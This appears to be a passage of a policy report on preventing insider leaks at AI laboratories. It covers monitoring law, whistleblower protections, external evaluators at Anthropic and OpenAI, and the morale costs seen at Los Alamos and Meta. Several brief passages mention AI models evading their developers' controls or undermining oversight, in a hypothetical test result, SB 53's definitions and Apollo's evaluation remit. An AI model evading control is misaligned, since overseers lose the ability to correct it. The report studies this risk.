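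A laboratory may be able to deter some leaks by bluffing. Staff at OpenAI may now write more carefully because they have read that the company uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers, whether or not it has ever found one. Experience with drunk driving suggests that such effects fade. Tyler describes a publicized crackdown that reduced offenses until drivers realized that the actual risk of being caught was still low and returned to their old habits. Employees can likewise learn that the risk is low whenever a leaked story appears and nobody loses a job over it.

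Successful spying stays secret, so employees can't learn from it how weak the monitoring is. A bluff about the monitoring might therefore deter a lone employee who is thinking of selling secrets to a foreign state for longer than it deters one who is thinking of talking to reporters. A spy service is harder to fool, because if it has several sources inside the laboratory, it knows how many of them have been caught and can tell a nervous recruit that the monitoring is weaker than the company claims.

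## Legal limits on monitoring and the protection of whistleblowers

Monitoring can deter leaks only if staff know about it, and in the United States telling them also makes most of it lawful. American law puts few limits on what an employer may read on its own systems. It is stricter about what the employer does after reading it, especially if an employee has reported a danger to the authorities. European law also restricts what the employer may read.

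### What a US employer may read

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intercept other people's calls and messages or to break into stored ones, but its exceptions cover most of what a laboratory would want to do. Interception is legal if one party to the conversation consents, and employees usually consent by accepting a policy that warns them of monitoring. A company may also read messages stored on an email or chat service that it provides. Another exception lets a company listen in on its own telephone lines in the ordinary course of business. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that under this exception an employer may listen to a personal call only long enough to recognize that it is personal.

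These exceptions don't extend to private accounts. An employer that opens an employee's personal email with a password saved on a work laptop may be breaking the law. California law, unlike federal law, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording, so a laboratory there that transcribes its meetings needs the agreement of any outside guests.

California employers generally may not demand access to an employee's personal accounts or text messages. However, they may request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and may use it only for that investigation. OpenAI's request to see three researchers' Signal chats may have fallen within this exception, depending on what evidence the company already had.

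### Lie detectors and complaints about work

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. The ban covers any device used to judge a person's honesty, including voice-stress analyzers, so it would probably cover AI software meant to detect lies from someone's voice.

One exception could apply to a leak. An employer investigating a specific theft or act of industrial espionage may request a polygraph test from an employee who had access to what was taken, if it reasonably suspects that employee and explains why in writing. Access alone is generally not enough, so the laboratory in the earlier example could not simply test all nine people the article's contents pointed to. It also could not dismiss someone just for failing or refusing the test.

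The act exempts government employers and lets federal agencies test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. If a laboratory works for the Defense Department, the government might therefore give its staff tests that the laboratory itself could not give.

The National Labor Relations Act protects another kind of message that a leak detector might flag. Under the act, most private-sector employees may act together to improve their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. Engineers may complain to each other or to a newspaper about long hours or the monitoring itself, and their employer may not spy on such activity or punish it. But the act excludes supervisors and doesn't clearly cover fears about a product. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat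 in their nursing home, because their complaint concerned the patients' welfare and not their own working conditions. Researchers who warn that a model endangers the public could lose for the same reason.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees since January 2023. Large employers must tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and employees can request a copy of it, with some exceptions.

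Further regulations, in effect since January 2026, require a company to carry out a risk assessment if it systematically observes its staff and uses software to infer things such as their reliability or behavior. User-behavior analytics would often meet that description. Companies that were already doing this have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

The rules on automated decisions cover software that replaces, or almost entirely replaces, human judgment in decisions such as suspending or dismissing someone. They apply from 1 January 2027 to companies that already use such software. A company will have to notify employees beforehand, explain a decision on request, and in many cases offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. A laboratory can avoid these duties if an analyst who understands the anomaly score reviews it along with other evidence and has the authority to overrule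 it.

Separate civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated systems. They are relevant to software that flags foreign staff more often because of their English or travel.

### Necessity and proportion in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a laboratory usually can't rely on its employees' consent as the legal basis for monitoring them, because people who depend on an employer for their income can't freely refuse. Instead, it normally has to show that the monitoring serves a legitimate interest, that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose, and that the employees' interests don't outweigh its own. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate interest, so most disputes are about the other two requirements.

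The law would probably allow a laboratory to log every access to a server that holds model weights, but not to have a language model read every private remark on Slack for years, because narrower measures could protect most of its secrets. Searching nine suspects' work messages from the week before an article appeared would be easier to defend. Before starting any such monitoring, the laboratory would also have to assess the risks to its staff. In Germany, it would need the works council's agreement if employees had elected one.

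The European Court of Human Rights applied similar tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account for several days, including some to his fiancée, and then dismissed him for using the account privately. The court ruled in his favor because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. Two years later, in *López Ribalda v. Spain*, the court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where managers had good reason to suspect serious theft. Secret monitoring can therefore be lawful in Europe, but it needs a specific suspicion and a limited scope.

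The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. It would not cover software that detects anger from the words an engineer types, although the GDPR would still apply.

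The AI Act also classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027.

### Which warnings the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can't be held liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking. Neither law helps much when the danger an employee wants to report breaks no law, which is common with AI because it is newer than most of the rules.

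SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and partly fills this gap. It protects reports that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Catastrophic risks include a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

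The main weakness of SB 53 is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who designs training methods may know more about a danger than the risk team does but have no protection under this law.

| Disclosure | Does US or California law protect it? |
|---|---|
| Any employee reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency | Yes, under California's general law |
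| A risk assessor tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that is legal | Yes, under SB 53 |
| A training researcher reports the same danger | Probably not |
| A risk assessor describes the danger to an outside evaluator | Not under SB 53 |
| Anyone describes the danger to a reporter | Generally not |
| Several engineers tell a reporter about their working hours | Usually, under labor law, unless they are supervisors |

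In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it also protects some disclosures to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The campaign for these protections grew out of a 2024 dispute over the exit agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The agreements included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former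 employees from the promise.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has long barred companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations.

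After the dispute, OpenAI stopped using earned shares to keep former staff quiet, but it kept its ordinary confidentiality agreements, which still cover trade secrets. SB 53 has since barred frontier developers from using contracts or policies to block the reports the law protects. An employee who left a laboratory today could therefore criticize it more safely than in 2024, but could still be sued for giving a reporter the technical details behind the criticism.

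### The stalled federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend protection nationwide. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would cover people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if assessing risk was not part of their job. Grassley argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from approaching the government, including Congress.

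The bill would also protect employees who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. This protection would help a monopolist as well as the public, because an engineer who complains that too many people can access the model weights is trying to prevent a leak. Several OpenAI employees reportedly raised such concerns for years.

The bill has not become law. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the Senate referred it to committee on 15 May 2025. In August 2026, Sayidali and her coauthors were still urging lawmakers to expand it. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In October 2026, three House members introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky,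 Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

### When the software flags a report to a regulator

Suppose a risk analyst at a California laboratory finds test results showing that a new model evaded the company's controls. Managers have left the results out of the public safety report. The analyst emails the Attorney General's office from a work account and attaches two pages of the results. The laboratory's leak-tracing software detects secret material addressed to an outside recipient and flags the message.

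The company may generally read the email, because the analyst sent it on a company system under a policy that allows monitoring. But reading it creates a legal risk. If the company later dismisses the analyst, the analyst has to show that the report contributed to the decision. A company that never knew about the report has a good defense, but the software's log removes that defense by showing that the company read the email. Under SB 53, once the analyst has shown that the report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the analyst anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

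The company can investigate the danger, and should do so first. It can confirm that the address really belongs to the Attorney General, since a spy could use one that looks similar. It can ask the office to keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and SB 53 already exempts such reports from public-records requests. If the analyst had also copied a thousand unrelated files to a private drive, the company could investigate that separately. The company would be wise to give the case to people who don't manage the analyst.

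The laboratory must not dismiss, demote or suspend the analyst for the report, or order the analyst to stop talking to the office. Software that holds suspicious emails before delivery is also a problem, because a policy that prevents a protected disclosure is illegal. If the analyst had used the anonymous internal channel instead, running the tracing tool to identify the writer would defeat the channel's purpose and could be strong evidence of retaliation.

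A laboratory could avoid much of this trouble by exempting messages to verified government addresses from content scanning, or by sending any alerts about them to an outside lawyer. The exemption would add little risk of theft, since the messages could reach only those agencies. But an analyst can't easily check that the exemption works, and may prefer to write to the agency from home. Doing so is lawful if the report is protected, but the security team might then find copied documents with nothing to show that they were copied for a legitimate reason.

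Proving retaliation is hard even when the burden of proof favors the employee. Sayidali and her coauthors point to a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Monitoring makes such disputes harder for an employee to win, because it gives the company more violations to cite.

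### Does stopping theft also stop warnings?

The main argument against near-total monitoring is that it could stop employees from exposing misconduct by the leaders who control it. If the leaders of an AI monopolist misused their systems, for example by secretly training a model to obey one executive or by using it to manipulate an election, outsiders would have no rival system to compare it with and little evidence of their own. The warning would have to come from someone inside. That person would do much the same things as a thief, such as opening files outside their normal work, copying some and contacting an outsider. A monitoring system good enough to stop the thief would probably stop the whistleblower too, and its alerts would go to people who answer to the accused leaders.

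A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If $k$ employees notice the abuse and each independently has a chance $w$ of warning someone outside, the chance of at least one warning is

$$1-(1-w)^k.$$

If 20 such employees each had a 10% chance of disclosing the abuse, there would be an 88% chance that the public or the authorities heard about it. If monitoring reduced each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 33%. The same formula gives the chance of a serious leak, so any general measure that lowers the risk of leaks from insiders is likely to lower the chance of a warning as well.

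The usual reply is that warnings and secrets are different kinds of information. The Attorney General would need to know if a model obeyed a single executive, but not how to train a competing model. A laboratory could therefore block almost every channel for sending information outside the company and leave a few open for warnings, such as a confidential line to a regulator or a team of outside evaluators who have access to its systems and secrets but publish only their conclusions.

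This reply is right in principle, because most warnings would be useless to a rival, but the evidence behind a warning may be useful to one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings, who said that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. So a company can have a sincere reason to remove the most convincing part of a report.

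### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies tried a version of this arrangement in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters reported that both companies privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage anyone from confiding in the evaluators.

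Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators would study it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

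OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described them as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The terms of two of the four organizations involved are public in some detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
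| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
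| Right to reveal the limits | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May state whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to reveal the limits an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion, the evaluators can at least tell readers that something important is missing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so the company's managers can't hide a finding from everyone.

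There is also some evidence that evaluators will publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, before its team moved in, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff was too small and poorly framed. A later METR review revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Publishing that figure is a good example of a warning that reveals no secret, since the public learns something important about the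 pace of AI but a rival couldn't use the number to build anything.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgment because they can't see most of the evidence. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for readers to rely on that judgment. There is no settled method for measuring the risk, Cotra argues, so experts need to see and dispute the evidence themselves. If Cotra is right, evaluators can warn of a risk but can't settle whether the warning is justified.

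The arrangements are much weaker against an abuse of power by the company's leaders. OpenAI's assessors study how models behave and how well the company tests, monitors and understands them, but none is assigned to check what executives do with the models. OpenAI also decides which models and records the assessors may see. A leader who planned to misuse AI would probably use an unreleased model, which Transluce can't write about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but concludes that the program does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

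An employee who knew about such an abuse could tell the evaluators, but Apollo could publish the account only if OpenAI confirmed it or there was independent proof. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would alert readers but not tell them what had happened. The employee would also be taking a risk, since Tomek Korbak lost his job at OpenAI in a dispute that he says was about his contact with METR. According to Chan, he and the two researchers dismissed with him fear that the company's messages about the case have made colleagues less willing to speak openly.

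SB 53 doesn't remove that risk, because its list of people who may receive a protected report doesn't include outside evaluators. The law protects an employee who describes a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but it may not protect one who tells an evaluator working in the same office. California could add qualified evaluators to the list, and laboratories could promise not to monitor conversations with them. Neither change would reveal training methods to rivals, provided the evaluators protected their notes as carefully as the laboratory protects its own.

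A regulator is better placed to receive a warning about the company's leaders because it can investigate without their permission. But the monopolist could be a government, or a laboratory working closely with one. A federal authority might then be involved in the abuse, and if the work were classified, an employee could not lawfully describe it to a state attorney general. The remaining official routes would be inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, whose members would need enough independence and technical help to act on what they heard.

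## Costs in morale, hiring and speed

Lawful monitoring can still do harm, mostly to employees who would never leak anything. They may feel distrusted, work more slowly or resign, and candidates may turn down job offers. This is a serious problem for an AI monopolist, which needs very good people to stay ahead, at least until AI can replace them. Everyone who leaves also takes secrets with them.

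### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, and two teams have pooled the results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the first team's analysis, combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the first analysis. Both report effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

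| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues | Chance that a monitored worker scores higher than an unmonitored one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (3,467 people) | 0.11 (8,194 people) | 56% to 61% |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (3,044 people) | −0.10 (3,258 people) | 44% to 49% |
| Performance | 0.05 (6,304 people) | −0.01 (9,497 people) | 49% to 53% |

The last column translates the correlations into plainer terms. Suppose we pick one monitored and one unmonitored worker at random and ask which of them is more stressed. If monitoring made no difference, the answer would be the monitored one half the time. With a correlation of $r$, groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve, the chance is

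$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A correlation of 0.11 gives 56%. This is a small effect, and most of the difference in stress between two workers has other causes. However, an average can hide a few people who suffer badly, and a laboratory might lose exactly those people.

Neither Ravid and colleagues nor Siegel and colleagues found a reliable effect of monitoring on overall performance. Siegel and colleagues found an effect on satisfaction, but the estimate by Ravid and colleagues is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Both teams found that monitoring raises stress, and the effect in a real job may be larger than the average suggests. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in workplaces but none in laboratory experiments. They mention one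 experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from years of employment under constant observation.

Most of the workplace studies took place in call centers, where employers usually monitor people to make them work faster. Monitoring was correlated with higher stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27), but hardly at all when it didn't (−0.02), and satisfaction was lower where workers had performance targets. Software that looks for leaks normally doesn't give feedback or set targets, so it might bother people less than call-center monitoring does.

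On the other hand, it may have to read private remarks. Ravid and colleagues class monitoring of thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal email, as the most invasive kind. They also found that workers' attitudes were worst where the employer gave no reason for the monitoring, and mildly positive where its purpose was safety or administration. Each of these results rests on only three samples, but they suggest that a laboratory should explain why it monitors people. An explanation may not make monitoring less stressful, since stress rose by about the same amount whatever the purpose.

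Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the newest is from 2022, so none could have tested how people react when a current language model reads their messages and assesses their loyalty.

### Meta's tracking program

Meta's experience is more recent, although the company was not looking for leakers. In April 2026 it told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a program to train AI agents on how people use computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, citing the original Reuters report, described software that recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and occasionally captured their screens.

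Meta employees at first could not opt out of the tracking. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that some had distributed flyers for a petition and that colleagues in Britain had begun recruiting for a union, though the campaign was small for a company of Meta's size. One employee told the BBC that the situation was "very dystopian", according to Quartz (2026). By June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

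This did not satisfy the opponents, and the number of signatures passed 1,800. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees worried about the software capturing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared they were training their own replacements. Meta suspended the program after one of its engineers found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned.

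Some of this anger would not carry over to a leak-prevention program, which doesn't threaten anyone's job and has a purpose that many employees would accept. A petition is also a poor measure of how many people will resign. But a laboratory trying to prevent leaks could not make Meta's concessions, because a thief could opt out, or pause the tracking for half an hour and copy the files. The laboratory would also have more to lose from a mistake like Meta's, because its monitoring records would contain the secrets it was trying to protect.

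### Los Alamos after Wen Ho Lee

The closest historical parallel is the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which imposed new controls on scientists who had spent their careers on secret work and could often find better-paid jobs elsewhere. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, had been under pressure for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes years of increasingly critical reviews, followed in 1998 by intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department.

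Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos and a naturalized US citizen, came under suspicion and lost his job in March 1999. The Energy Department then required polygraph tests for key staff, and the laboratories had to limit travel. In May 2000 Los Alamos staff noticed that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing. Searchers found them on 16 June behind a photocopier, outside the vault where they belonged, and nobody could explain how they got there.

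Baker and Hamilton (2000), a former senator and a former congressman, concluded in their official review, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, that the combined effects of the Lee affair, a recent fire and the hard-drive investigation had "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. Employees had seen FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices. Prosecutors had questioned their colleagues before a grand jury, and some of those colleagues had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers.

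Some rules also hindered scientific work. One scientist told the reviewers that the safest and most secure way to work was to do no work at all. Certain employees could no longer run computer programs they needed, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks and a rule presumably meant to keep anyone from leaving a machine unattended got in the way.

The crackdown may even have made the laboratory less secure. Staff recalled that three or four years earlier, officials had encouraged them to report violations, and the number of reports had shot up. Then, they said, the officials started to go after the people who reported. In The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, a Los Alamos spokesman said that people who fear a criminal investigation will think twice before reporting a violation. Jack Teixeira's colleagues had a similar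 fear.

### Other reasons why scientists left

It is harder to say how many people the new controls drove away, because the public figures all have other possible explanations. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico told the Senate in September 2000 that recruitment of top scientists was at an all-time low and that some leading ones were beginning to quit. He said the numbers existed, but he didn't give them in his speeches in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000). He also admitted to a local interest, since two of the laboratories were in his state and he was asking for more money for them.

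| What happened | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Sandia, another weapons laboratory, hired fewer than 100 people in 2000, after more than 400 the year before | A tight budget, which Sandia itself gave as the reason |
| No Chinese graduate student applied for the top Los Alamos fellowships in February 2000, when about half of the ten finalists would once have been ethnic Chinese | A boycott over the treatment of Lee |
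| Los Alamos lost half its computing scientists in three years, by one employee's estimate | High pay in the technology industry |
| Foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000 | Growth in the number of foreign scientists throughout the United States |

The first row comes from *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000), which covered a public forum with senior laboratory officials. The officials blamed polygraphs, travel limits and the spy scandal for low morale, but the laboratories also had to compete with companies that offered stock options. The deputy director of Los Alamos thought a lack of basic research was a serious problem too. Basic research attracted young scientists to the laboratory but took up only 7.4% of the budget. Domenici also mentioned an early-retirement program at the University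 of California, which ran Los Alamos. The university had designed the program for professors, but weapons scientists could use it too.

The fall in Chinese applications is the clearest sign that the laboratories lost talent because of security measures. The historian Iris Chang describes it as the success of an unofficial boycott, and Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly organizations had called on Asian American scientists to refuse jobs at federal laboratories. Those scientists were reacting to how the government had treated one person, and they might have accepted routine monitoring that applied equally to everyone.

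Foreign scientists in open research also suffered. Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose work was unclassified, lost a foreign colleague who no longer felt comfortable there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. He also had to withdraw a job offer to a researcher he had spent almost a year trying to recruit. The growth in foreign students suggests that there was no general exodus, but the count stops in 2000, which may be too early to show the full effect.

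The damage was not permanent either, or at least the laboratories made up for it. In 2005 GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* found the weapons sites' methods of recruiting and keeping people with critical skills generally effective. By then the auditors were more worried about the age of the workforce. About 37% of the roughly 10,200 critically skilled workers were over 51, so many would soon retire however the laboratories treated them.

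The evidence suggests that a harsh crackdown can severely damage morale within a year or two. It doesn't show what polygraphs or monitoring would have done on their own, because the weapons laboratories were also going through a spy case, a criminal investigation and budget cuts. The effect on an AI laboratory could be smaller, because it can offer stock options that the weapons laboratories couldn't, or larger, because its researchers can move to a rival across town and do nearly the same work.

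In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the chair of a commission that studied the laboratories between 2000 and 2002 recommended protecting a few sensitive "islands" well instead of covering the whole "ocean" of research with rules. The chair also advised checking trusted people openly, selectively and without getting in their way. This advice would suit a laboratory that mainly wanted to protect model weights on a few servers, but it is harder to follow for training methods, which many researchers know and discuss every day.

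### What suspicion does to the people suspected

Lee's case shows how far an investigation can go before anyone establishes what happened. News reports called him a spy, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They indicted him in December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent about nine months in jail without bail, mostly in isolation. He then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Lee had broken the rules on classified files, but he was punished before any trial as if for a much worse crime than the one he admitted.

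The search for whoever had moved the hard drives affected more people. The team with access to the drives belonged to a division where, according to Domenici, about 40 experienced scientists had been under investigation for 14 weeks. Some had worked there for more than 30 years. Each had reason to think investigators might blame them, though most cannot have been responsible. An AI laboratory that narrows the suspects in a leak to the nine employees who had access to the leaked facts puts at least eight innocent people in the same position, unless it can keep the inquiry secret.

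Suspicion can also spread to people who merely resemble the suspect. One Asian American scientist reported a question at work about "dual loyalties" (*Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*, Los Angeles Times). An Energy Department commission collected many reports of racial bias in 2000, but the department's inspector general found no evidence of it the following year (Glanz, 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*). Both could be right if the bias appeared mainly in remarks and suspicions that left no trace in personnel records. Applicants' beliefs about bias may have mattered as much to recruitment as which review was correct.

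Monitoring software will produce false alarms at any realistic setting, so a laboratory has to decide in advance how it will treat the people the software flags. Someone whom analysts can clear by checking a project list may never learn about the alarm, but colleagues will notice if the laboratory suspends a person's access before investigating. Suppose the software flags 30 innocent people in a staff of 3,000 and each loses access for two weeks. The laboratory loses little more than one person's work for a year, which is trivial for a company of that size, but the 30 people could miss a major project and wonder for years whether their managers still trust them.

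### Foreign researchers and the June lockout

US laboratories depend heavily on people who are likely to be the first to face such suspicion. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure overstates how many people a rule about foreign citizens would affect, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But the Lee case showed that US citizens can come under suspicion too.

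China is both the country whose spies the laboratories fear most and a major source of their talent. Just Security cites a study in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The Chinese government also recruits top researchers abroad, including some with no previous ties to the country. A laboratory that makes its Chinese employees feel unwelcome might therefore push them toward China, the competitor it most wants to stay ahead of.

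The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to bar foreign employees who had helped build its models from using the best ones. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

The order concerned exports, not leaks, but a laboratory that restricted access by nationality because it feared spies would exclude many of the same people. The harm would grow as AI did more of the work, because researchers barred from the best internal model would lack the main tool of their job. People may be able to wait eighteen days, but foreign staff at any laboratory have reason to worry about the next order. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

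Departures are also a security problem. Suppose the imagined laboratory keeps a staff of 1,000 but loses and replaces 100 people a year, and each current or former employee has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious leak. Over five years, current staff account for 5,000 person-years of risk. The 500 leavers add about 1,250 more, since on average each has been gone for two and a half years by the end. The chance of at least one serious leak in that time is about 46%, compared with 39% if we count only current staff.

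If resentment of monitoring raised departures to 150 a year, former staff would account for 1,875 person-years, and the chance would rise to about 50%. The monitoring would have to reduce the risk from current staff by one eighth to bring the chance back to 46%. If it reduced that risk by 22%, as the restaurant software reduced theft by waiters, the chance would be about 44%, and most of the benefit would be lost. These numbers are invented, and an extra 50 departures a year is a lot for monitoring alone to cause, but a program that drives people away can easily cancel much of its effect.

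### Security against speed

Security can also slow down the people who stay. Baker and Hamilton describe the conflict between security and science as an old one, because good science needs open access to information and free debate, which compartmentation restricts. At an AI laboratory, researchers might have to wait for an extra approval, be unable to open a dataset, or never hear about a colleague's idea that they could have used.

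Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who blamed competition for weak security, wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that moving fast matters more to AI leaders than being secure, even against "our greatest national adversaries". Responding to similar criticism from employees, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company was one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security program was working.

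DePue and Widmann could both be right, since a company can spend heavily on security and still reject any measure that delays its next model. Neither said how much the stricter measures would slow the companies down. Reuters also pointed out that added security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public, which gives their managers another reason to avoid delays.

Whether a laboratory should accept a slowdown depends on how far ahead it is. Let $L$ be its lead in months, $h$ the yearly chance of a leak that would wipe out the lead, $e$ the share of such leaks that the security measures prevent, and $s$ the share of research speed they cost. Each year the measures save an average of $heL$ months of lead and cost $12s$ months, so they are worthwhile if

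$$heL > 12s.$$

The imagined laboratory has a yearly leak risk of about 9.5%, counting only its 1,000 current staff. If security measures slowed research by 10%, the laboratory would lose 1.2 months of progress every year. Even measures that prevented every leak would then be worth the delay only if the laboratory's lead was longer than about 12.6 months. If they prevented half of all leaks, the lead would have to be longer than about 25 months.

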